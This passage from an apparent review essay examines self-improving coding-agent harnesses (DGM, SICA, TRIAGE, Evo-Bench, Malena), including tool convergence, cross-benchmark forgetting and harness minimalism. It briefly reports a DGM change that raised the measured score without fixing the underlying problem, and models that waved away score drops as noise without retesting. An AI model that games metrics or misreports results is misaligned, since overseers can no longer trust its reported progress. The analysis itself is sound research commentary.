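DGM's diagnosis prompt gave o1 more than a record of failure. It started with an overview of the agent's code, with separate entries for the main file, the `tools/` folder and the utilities. A list of design advice followed:

- Tools should work in any GitHub repository, without hardcoded paths or behaviour.
- The agent picks suitable tools by itself, so the workflow shouldn't force it to use one.
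- The agent readily uses common tools such as a shell or a file editor, while niche ones may need explicit instructions.

The prompt gave "better or new tools usable across any repository" as its example of an improvement to general coding ability, so a model shown a crude file editor will probably propose a better one.

The starting editor made this even more likely, because its description named features it lacked: "No partial/line-range edits or partial viewing are supported." But this line can't have prompted string replacement in the winning lineage. The agent had deleted it in the previous step, when it added partial viewing, so o1 could only infer from the code and the remaining description that partial edits were missing.

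The `edit_line_ranges` example in the additional prompt for Polyglot may come from an older case of convergence. It illustrates a warning against certain schema arguments, and a warning that specific probably came from an earlier trial in which an agent wrote such an argument and caused an error. If so, the designers were partly passing on an idea their agents had already had.

Steering doesn't explain everything that DGM added. Four of the six changes in the SWE-bench lineage concern the workflow rather than a tool, even though the prompt's example was about tools. The unused ranking function and the empty error handler were hints for two of those workflow changes, but no similar hint is visible for the retry loop.

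In SICA, the benchmarks for file editing and symbol location strongly pushed the agent toward these features, and the prompts added to that pressure. The coding sub-agent's instructions include "don't write files fully end-to-end in one go" and advice to find the most minimal way to make a change. But its only file-writing tool could only overwrite files, which made the instructions awkward to follow. The first update partly fixed this.

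### One recipe in eight languages

Evidence from a single run can't separate needs from steering. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, kept the self-improvement method the same and varied the programming language and the model. (This is not the group behind SWE-agent.)

Their system, TRIAGE, builds on AHE. It can change the prompts, the tools, a memory of at most 12 short lessons, and hooks, which are code that can add a message before the model's next step. Each run started with a shell and a short prompt that gave no advice on tests, builds or checking. It then had three rounds of improvement on 20 bug-fixing tasks in one language. The same model attempted the tasks and rewrote the harness.

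The table shows the share of separate test tasks solved before and after.

| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9% → 87.1% | 34.3% → 65.7% | 22.9% → 27.1% |
| Java | 2.9% → 82.9% | 24.3% → 54.3% | 22.9% → 28.6% |
| C | 30.0% → 81.7% | 38.3% → 65.0% | 28.3% → 36.7% |
| JavaScript | 31.5% → 75.9% | 38.9% → 59.3% | 33.3% → 31.5% |
| TypeScript | 34.6% → 86.5% | 44.2% → 63.5% | 46.2% → 44.2% |
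| Rust | 11.1% → 72.2% | 18.5% → 35.2% | 24.1% → 20.4% |
| Go | 13.0% → 37.0% | 18.5% → 33.3% | 22.2% → 22.2% |
| Python | 75.0% → 73.2% | 73.2% → 66.1% | 67.9% → 67.9% |

(The percentages fit 26 to 35 tasks per language with two or three attempts each, rather than the 50 tasks and three attempts that the paper describes.)

To compare the harnesses, Yang and colleagues split each one into separate rules and labelled every rule with the general idea behind it and any concrete commands, file patterns or conventions it contained. They measured the overlap between two languages' harnesses as the number of labels found in both divided by the number found in either. If two harnesses have ten ideas each and share seven, the overlap is 7/13, or 0.54.

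The average overlap in ideas was 0.55 for Haiku and 0.57 for DeepSeek, while the overlap in concrete details was 0.12 and 0.14. For example, Haiku's harnesses for C++ and Go both include a rule to check that the code compiles, but the C++ version uses `make -j4` and the Go version uses `go build`. Other shared rules are to keep changes small and to start from the failing test rather than the bug report.

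The agents' tools serve the same functions as those in human-designed harnesses but take different forms, as would be expected if both were built to meet the same needs. The similarity is also consistent with the agents recalling their training data, since any coding model has read that programmers should compile and test their code.

One common rule, never to edit test files, is harder to explain by recall, because programmers normally add a test when they fix a bug. The harnesses for both C++ and Go start with this rule because of how the benchmark grades fixes. It applies its own changes to the test files after the agent has finished. If the agent has edited the same files, the changes can conflict, in which case no test runs and even a correct fix scores zero.

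Much of the gain seems to come from this rule. Across all the runs, the evolved harnesses solved 256 tasks more reliably than the starting harness did. In 81% of these, the starting agent's patch had touched a test file. Yang and colleagues stress that the main mistake varies by language, but the figure suggests that avoiding this one mistake accounts for much of the improvement. The agents' shared need for the rule came partly from the benchmark.

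The additions also matched the mistakes each model made. GPT-5-mini seldom edited test files, and its memory has no rule against doing so. Across the 24 combinations of language and model, the rate of detectable mistakes at the start correlated strongly with the later gain (r = 0.81). Python had the lowest rate and no gain. Such a close match would be less likely if the models had only written down good advice they already knew.

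But the recipe also suggested some of the fixes. TRIAGE sorts failures into categories that people defined, and one category specifically covers the conflict over test files. A table then recommends where to make changes and sometimes what to write. For runs that exceed their budget, it recommends "greps, no re-reads, minimal edits". Haiku's Go harness includes a similar lesson, which is to search with grep first and avoid printing whole large files.

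### A weak model in the editor's role

Yang and colleagues also varied the model that rewrites the harness, but only for Go. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still attempted the tasks.

| Model that rewrote the harness | Tasks solved | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting harness) | 18.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.6% | 17.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.2% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.3% | 14.8 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, gained about 92% as much as Sonnet. All three models dealt with the edits to test files.

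The result counts against the idea that harness improvements depend on a strong model's superior knowledge. But it doesn't rule out recall, because a small model's training data also includes plenty of ordinary programming advice. The recipe had also already identified the main problem, so the small model may have had to do little more than write the rule down. Yang and colleagues credit their diagnostic loop for the result, but they didn't test the loop without its failure categories.

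The differences between the three models are also far too small to rank them. The standard error of DeepSeek's gain in the main experiment is 7.5 points, so the small model could be noticeably worse or better than Sonnet. The comparison might also differ in a language where the gain depends on more than one obvious mistake.

### What carried over between languages

If agents in different languages share needs, a harness from one language should help in another. Yang and colleagues measured this with DeepSeek as the share of the original gain that a transferred harness retains:

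retention = (transferred score − starting score) / (native score − starting score)

The native score is the score with the harness evolved for that language. In C++, the starting score was 34.3% and the native score was 65.7%, so a transferred harness that scored 50% would keep half of the gain.

They first condensed the memories from all languages into ten general rules without any commands or file names. These rules retained the full gain in Go and JavaScript, but only 68% in Java, 65% in C++ and 48% in TypeScript. They then moved complete harnesses between five languages, which helped in 18 of 20 cases and retained 63% of the gain on average. The general ideas were therefore useful on their own, though agents in some languages also needed the local details.

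The worst transfer was from JavaScript to TypeScript, with a retention of −2.30, which corresponds to a score of about zero. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the JavaScript harness lacking a rule to compile the code, which TypeScript's tests don't always do. That can't be the whole reason, because the starting harness also lacked this rule and still solved 44.2% of the TypeScript tasks. Something in the transferred harness must have prevented success, such as a wrong instruction for submitting the patch.

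None of this shows a recurring need for special tools, because TRIAGE "essentially never writes tools". In one experiment, the researchers gave Haiku a ready-made tool for finding duplicated code, on tasks where it seemed useful. The evolved harness fell from 11.1% to 9.3% with the tool but rose from 11.1% to 22.2% without it. They conclude that tools were less useful than rules in this setting. The table of recommended changes also favours prompts, memory and hooks, which may have steered TRIAGE away from writing tools. Advice recurred in these runs, whereas DGM and SICA had mainly converged on an editor.

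### How new SICA's ideas were

Robeyns and colleagues had trouble getting SICA to propose changes that were novel, feasible and interesting. A poor idea was expensive because it required a long editing session and then a full round of benchmarks. The 15 rounds cost $7,000, an average of about $470 each.

This difficulty is consistent with recall, because a model that mostly reproduces known designs will produce few new ones. But SICA didn't need an original tool at the start. Its editor could only overwrite files, and the best available improvement was probably a tool that people had already built many times. Models can also write tools that no ordinary harness contains. For example, Live-SWE-agent wrote a reader for library catalogue files, clearly prompted by the task it was working on.

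The problem of early ideas shaping later ones arises because SICA's agent reads its own documentation and earlier results before it chooses the next feature. In the printed example, it looks for existing code that deals with diffs and then builds a `DiffSummarizer`. The list of updates has the same pattern, with several versions of the Smart Editor and three updates to symbol location.

SICA's ten editing updates are therefore closer to variations on one idea than to ten independent discoveries. Counting each as a separate match with human tools would greatly exaggerate the convergence.

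Path dependence should also make separate runs diverge, as Robeyns and colleagues suggest when they warn of higher variance between runs. If runs converge anyway, the cause must be something outside their own histories. In SICA and DGM, it could be the shared need for smaller edits, the shared model or the designers' hints. Robeyns and colleagues don't report repeated runs of SICA from the same start, so we don't know how much they would diverge.

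### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different response to certain changes in the set-up.

| Change | Informative result |
|---|---|
| Reword DGM's starting tools so that they no longer resemble Anthropic's | If `old_str` and `new_str` still appear, the model recalls them without a cue |
| Give a finished agent the same editor under familiar and invented names | If the familiar names score higher, familiarity matters |
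| Use only tasks with very short files | If agents stop adding partial edits, they had added them to meet a need |
| Remove the references to tools from the diagnosis prompt | If the additions change, the prompt was steering them |
| Invent a programming language with its own build and test commands | If agents write tools that fit the language, need matters more than recall of specific tools |

The first experiment would require little compute, because researchers could count the names in proposed editors without running a benchmark. They could collect dozens of proposals from the same starting agent, giving it the original descriptions for half of them and the reworded ones for the other half.

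Testing the effect of invented names on scores would cost more, about $9,300 at DGM's prices for 800 attempts with each version. The invented names would have to be as clear as the familiar ones, or the experiment would measure the effect of bad naming instead of familiarity.

An invented language would need to work in an unfamiliar way as well as have new keywords. If its functions still began with `def` and its tests still printed `PASSED`, a Python tool that the model remembered from training might work with small adjustments. The eight languages in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* are all common, and the models would have seen them in training.

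No published study appears to have run any of these experiments on a self-improving agent. The hashline tests come closest to the experiment with invented names, but they also changed the editing method, and their agents didn't modify themselves.

Yang and colleagues ran a small experiment that resembles the invented language. They added an artificial barrier to the environment so that running the failing test, the obvious step, produced an error message containing the remedy. The grader enforced the same barrier, and general advice couldn't remove it, so a useful harness would have had to record that specific remedy.

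TRIAGE instead wrote its usual advice about checking the work, and the score fell from 78.3% to 76.1% in one condition and from 76.1% to 71.7% in another. Yang and colleagues conclude that the system can recognise a recurring failure and apply a known discipline, but they have no evidence that it discovers new facts about its environment.

That supports the recall explanation over the need explanation, but the high starting scores weaken the test. If the agents already solved more than three quarters of the tasks, they must usually have overcome the barrier without a saved rule, perhaps by reading the error message, so a rule could add little. A better test would use a barrier that agents usually fail to overcome at first, with a remedy that is hard to find but easy to reuse in later tasks.

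## When added tools conflict, go stale or lower the score

TRIAGE's unhelpful advice lowered its score by about four points at most. Other additions have done far more damage. They can break the agent outright, or help with one kind of task and ruin performance on another. Some also stop being useful when a better model arrives.

### Versions that no longer work

Only 51.3% of DGM's new agents on SWE-bench could still edit code. At DGM's usual price, the ten test tasks cost about $58 per agent, so using them to identify the 39 or so broken agents would have cost about $2,300, a tenth of the whole run's budget.

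A version that still works but scores lower is harder to judge. Zhang and colleagues point to two versions in the winning lineage, from rounds 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. Later changes more than made up for both losses. A higher score can also be misleading, as in a separate DGM run where one change raised the measured score without solving the underlying problem.

A quick check before the full test doesn't catch every broken version. In one run described in *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve a harness, Qwen3.6-27B added retrieval, file and Python tools, and a verification step, and the score rose from 33.0 to 49.7 over ten rounds. The model then changed several parts at once. In round 15, a malformed verifier that the model's local check had missed crashed 159 of 160 tasks, and the score fell to 0.3.

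Repairs brought the score back to only 45.4, which was 4.3 points below the version from round 10. Qwen could have returned to that version, but it attributed most of the gap to noise and stopped with two rounds unused. Noise was probably not the whole explanation, because three versions with identical code had scored within 2.2 points of each other. Rerunning the round 10 version would have been a simple way to check this.

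DeepSeek-V4-Pro made a similar mistake. It reached its best score, 46.5, in round 3 and later dismissed that score as an outlier without retesting the version that produced it. A later addition required the agent to make three searches, which tripled the running time and left the score at 42.5. The version it submitted scored 42.6.

### Rules that suit only one kind of task

A harness can do very well on the tasks that shaped it and fail on others. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* tests this by improving a harness on one benchmark and then continuing on another. The researchers used three:

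- SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks), where the agent fixes a bug.
- SWT-Bench (50 tasks), where it writes a test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the corrected code.
- FeatureBench (30 tasks), where it adds a feature.

Every run started from mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4-Flash both attempted the tasks and revised the harness, where it could change the prompt, control flow and tools. The researchers compared nine rounds of AHE with five of Meta-Harness, which keeps every version that no other version beats on all measures.

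Both methods worked well on a single benchmark. On SWE-bench, AHE raised the score from 82% to 96% and Meta-Harness raised it to 94%. On SWT-Bench, both raised it from 82% to 100%. The researchers then took the best harness from each benchmark, ran five more rounds on one of the other two, and retested the result on the first. The score on the first benchmark fell sharply for almost all of the six possible ordered pairs. The table gives some of the results.

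| First benchmark | Second benchmark | Method | Score on the first, before | Score on the first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWT-Bench | AHE | 96% | 0% |
| SWE-bench | SWT-Bench | Meta-Harness | 94% | 2% |
| SWE-bench | FeatureBench | AHE | 96% | 68% |
| SWE-bench | FeatureBench | Meta-Harness | 94% | 32% |
| SWT-Bench | FeatureBench | Meta-Harness | 100% | 62% |

During the second stage, both methods judged new versions only on the second benchmark, so a version was not penalized for dropping what the first benchmark required.

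To find the causes, the researchers compared the harness code before and after the extra rounds and analysed more than 520 trajectories, the step-by-step records of the agent's attempts. They looked for tasks that the agent had solved before and now failed, and sorted the changes responsible into three types:

- Verification conflicts (87.1% of these cases) come from checks that suit only one benchmark. For example, a harness developed on SWT-Bench blocks a new test if it already passes on the buggy code.
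- Workflow conflicts (8.2%) come from a procedure that suits only one benchmark. One harness prompts the agent to write a regression test, confirm that it works, and then undo its changes to the source code.
- Budget conflicts (0.6%) come from rules about time and retries, such as a reminder to test less after repeated timeouts.

The remaining 4.1% fit none of these types.

The researchers then added one representative change of each type to AHE's best SWE-bench harness.

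| Harness | SWE-bench tasks solved | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Best harness | 96% | 246 s |
| With a verification conflict | 0% | 416 s |
| With a workflow conflict | 66% | 822 s |
| With a budget conflict | 96% | 440 s |

The score of zero is almost inevitable because the added check rejects any patch that changes files other than tests, and an agent can't fix a bug by changing only tests. DGM's patch check does the reverse and rejects patches that change only tests. Each check makes sense for its own benchmark, but a harness with both would reject every patch.

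This conflict also explains much of the 87.1%, because four of the six directions involve SWT-Bench, which requires the opposite kind of patch from the other two benchmarks. The share would probably be lower among more similar tasks.

The workflow change came from FeatureBench and lowered the score by 30 points, about as much as AHE's total drop from SWE-bench to FeatureBench. It makes the agent follow a long exploration procedure and blocks network commands such as `pip`, `curl` and `git`. The researchers think the agent lost access to useful resources. It may also have lost a shortcut, because `pip` and `git` can download a later release of the project that already contains the fix.

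The study doesn't test a remedy, but one trial produced something close to one. In that trial, SWT-Bench's prompts still had their original wording, and Meta-Harness added a branch that required source code for repair tasks and tests for test-writing tasks. The branch recognised test-writing tasks by fixed phrases in every SWT-Bench prompt. No such branch appeared after the researchers reworded the prompts for the main experiment.

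Simpler remedies may be enough. A harness is a small amount of code, so a developer can keep both versions and use whichever fits the task. A system could also retest each new version on some of the earlier tasks. DarwinX's limit on losses would have ruled out most of the harnesses in the first table if its tests had covered both benchmarks.

An average score can hide losses, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the share of tasks gained and the share lost separately. If an updated agent solves ten new tasks out of 100 but fails six that it used to solve, its score rises by only four points even though 16 results changed.

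### Useless parts that stay

A harmful addition lowers the score, so a test can catch it. An addition that does nothing is harder to get rid of.

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how a model can come to add an unnecessary guard. They gave five models the records of a simple board game and a choice of four additions to the harness, one of which blocks "special-rule violations". The game has no special rules, and the records marked every move as legal. None of the 60 runs enabled this guard when the moves had no noticeable pattern, but 15 of 60 did when a few games happened to repeat a square. The models' explanation was that the repetition probably broke a rule.

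Repetition matters in some real board games, and the idea seems to have come from them. Other patterns, such as moves that share a column, never triggered the guard in 180 runs. GLM-5.1 accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, and two models had none.

The prompt contributed to the mistake by describing the games as failing. When a model made a single proposal, either neutral wording or a statement that the rules were complete prevented the mistake. But in a loop that only added parts, the guard reappeared even with neutral wording, and stayed. It never changed the outcome of a game, so comparing scores gave no reason to reject it.

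Tools with a sensible purpose can also go unused. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with components that they could switch on and off. One component, similar to what Belcak and colleagues suggest, was a tool for retrieving old output that the harness had removed from the history. In 36 of the 64 set-ups that had the tool, the models never called it. Adding it to a harness that already deleted old output lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 0.4 percentage points, which is practically nothing.

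Removing a bad part late may not undo the damage. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which deleting the original harmful written skills recovered only some of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. They recommend making removal a normal part of self-improvement and limiting a harness's complexity.

### Reasoning steps around a reasoning model

SICA's run on AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, which test maths and science, is an early example of additions that may have hindered the model. The additions included an independent verifier and steps for systematic mathematical reasoning, and the score barely changed.

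Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of these additions did harm. The reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini, a model trained to reason in a long chain of thought before answering. Crude components that prompt such a model to reason, like those from updates 4 and 6, may interrupt a process that already works.

o3-mini did better alone than the whole agent did, which is compatible with this but doesn't test it. Questions went to Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, which could have lost points without interrupting anyone's reasoning. Removing only updates 4 and 6 from the finished agent would have been a better test.

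### The case for a smaller harness

SICA's result suggests a more general argument, which *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) makes for agents that build machine learning systems. Early models could only return one answer at a time, so developers wrote harnesses that ran the code, kept track of earlier attempts and decided what to try next. Models now learn to do all of this in training, so a harness that does it for them is redundant at best. Brilliantov and colleagues compare this to Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge.

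The agent Malena works in a single long session with access to files and a shell, plus small tools for submitting results, checking the remaining time and running jobs in the background. Malena's developers compared it with four elaborate harnesses on 30 machine learning competitions, with the same hardware and 24 hours per task. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena earned a medal in 62.5% of cases, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other harnesses.

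They also added common components to Malena and tested the results on 14 of the tasks.

| Version | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| Malena | 55.7% |
| With sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three copies in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three copies that can message each other | 33.3% |

The messages themselves seem to have done harm. Competition for hardware can't explain the difference between the last two versions, because the three copies shared one machine in both.

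Brilliantov and colleagues also cite evidence from ordinary coding agents. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) describes a test of 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, all with the same model, on 50 SWE-bench tasks. According to Brilliantov and colleagues, the test showed no statistically significant improvement across releases. Each release had two runs per task, so the standard error of a difference between two releases is about seven points, and the test could have missed a modest improvement.

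None of this shows that a strong model needs no harness. The largest gain that Brilliantov and colleagues measured came from giving the model a shell and files instead of a chat interface, and those are part of a harness too. A weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, did slightly better on average with one of the elaborate harnesses, though the difference could be chance. Malena was also more expensive to run, because a single session keeps rereading its own history. With GLM 5.2, a run cost about $12 in model use, compared with about $2 for a harness called AiScientist that starts fresh sessions. (Renting the hardware for 24 hours cost more than either.)

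### What a model can't absorb

Zhang and colleagues accept that better models allow simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks. But they argue that harder real-world tasks will require advanced tools, parallel workflows, external memory and outside verification, none of which a model can internalise.

This is most convincing for things that are physically outside the model. Training can't give a model access to a computer, a context window larger than the one it has, or a record of what happened in a project last week. Running parallel attempts also requires something to start the copies and collect their results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes detailed skills and retrieval tricks, which make up for a model's weaknesses and tend to become unnecessary, from limits on each agent's context and separate roles for agents, which don't obviously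 depend on the model's strength.

The argument is weaker for habits, such as checking a result or planning before editing, even when they started as harness code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Harness-Zero, a method that trains a model inside a specialised harness and then removes the harness. The trained model kept over 80% of the behaviours that had appeared only with the harness, and it did better than the original model with the harness.

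The reply supports keeping some tools, memory and parallel attempts, but not any particular version of them. For example, a model still needs a way to edit files, but a plain shell could provide that instead of DGM's editor.

### Taking the tools away

Fan and colleagues tested this directly by removing an agent's tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages. The removed editing tool replaced exact strings, much like DGM's. The agent kept the shell and the tools for planning and retrieving old output. They ran the agent with three sizes of Nemotron-3 and with Mistral-Medium-3.5.

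| Model | SWE-bench, all tools | SWE-bench, shell | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 10.2%, $0.03 | 13.5%, $0.14 | 3.4%, $0.02 |
| Nemotron 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 42.4%, $0.35 | 28.1%, $0.28 | 23.6%, $0.41 |
| Nemotron 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 69.4%, $1.11 | 44.9%, $2.43 | 50.6%, $1.70 |
| Mistral 128B | 68.6%, $3.14 | 45.4%, $1.72 | 37.1%, $2.22 | 43.8%, $2.75 |

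(The dollar figures are average costs per task.)

Within the Nemotron family, the results fit the idea that models stop needing their tools as they get stronger. The smallest model did much worse with only the shell, partly because it kept calling tools that no longer existed. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only runs ended after such calls. The largest model solved slightly more tasks with only the shell and cost about half as much on SWE-bench, because it could combine several operations in one command.

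Mistral doesn't fit. It had the highest SWE-bench score of the four with all tools but lost 23 points without them, and about a third of its shell-only runs ended before it had edited a file. Being good at fixing bugs and being good at working through a shell are evidently different skills, and a model may have one without the other. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral already used the shell for 72% of its actions when it had a choice, and there it did somewhat better without the other tools. (That difference is only six tasks.)

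When the agent lost the file tools, it also lost automatic syntax checks after each edit and a rule that it must read a file before changing it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. Losing those safeguards may have hurt Mistral's performance as much as losing the editor did.

As models improve, a component that once helped them solve more tasks may instead save money. Fan and colleagues switched off the harness's planning feature, which keeps a written task list in front of the model. The smallest Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench then fell from 25.2% to 13.6%. The largest Nemotron model and Mistral solved about as many tasks as before, but each task cost over 40% more, mostly because the models checked their finished edits more often.

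Weak models have the most to gain from a good harness, but they may be unable to use what self-improvement adds. *HarnessX* (2026) compares how often changes fixed the SWE-bench tasks they were meant to fix. With stronger models, the most productive kinds of change succeeded 39% to 48% of the time. With Qwen3.5-9B, every kind succeeded only about 5% of the time.

*The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite* (2026), a comparison of three current harnesses, describes how DeepAgents' developers are removing parts as models improve, while Pi's are adding them. Pi's additions include session records, recovery after failures and a catalogue of different models' quirks. These help the agent keep working through long runs without supervision, and an agent with a better model still needs that help.
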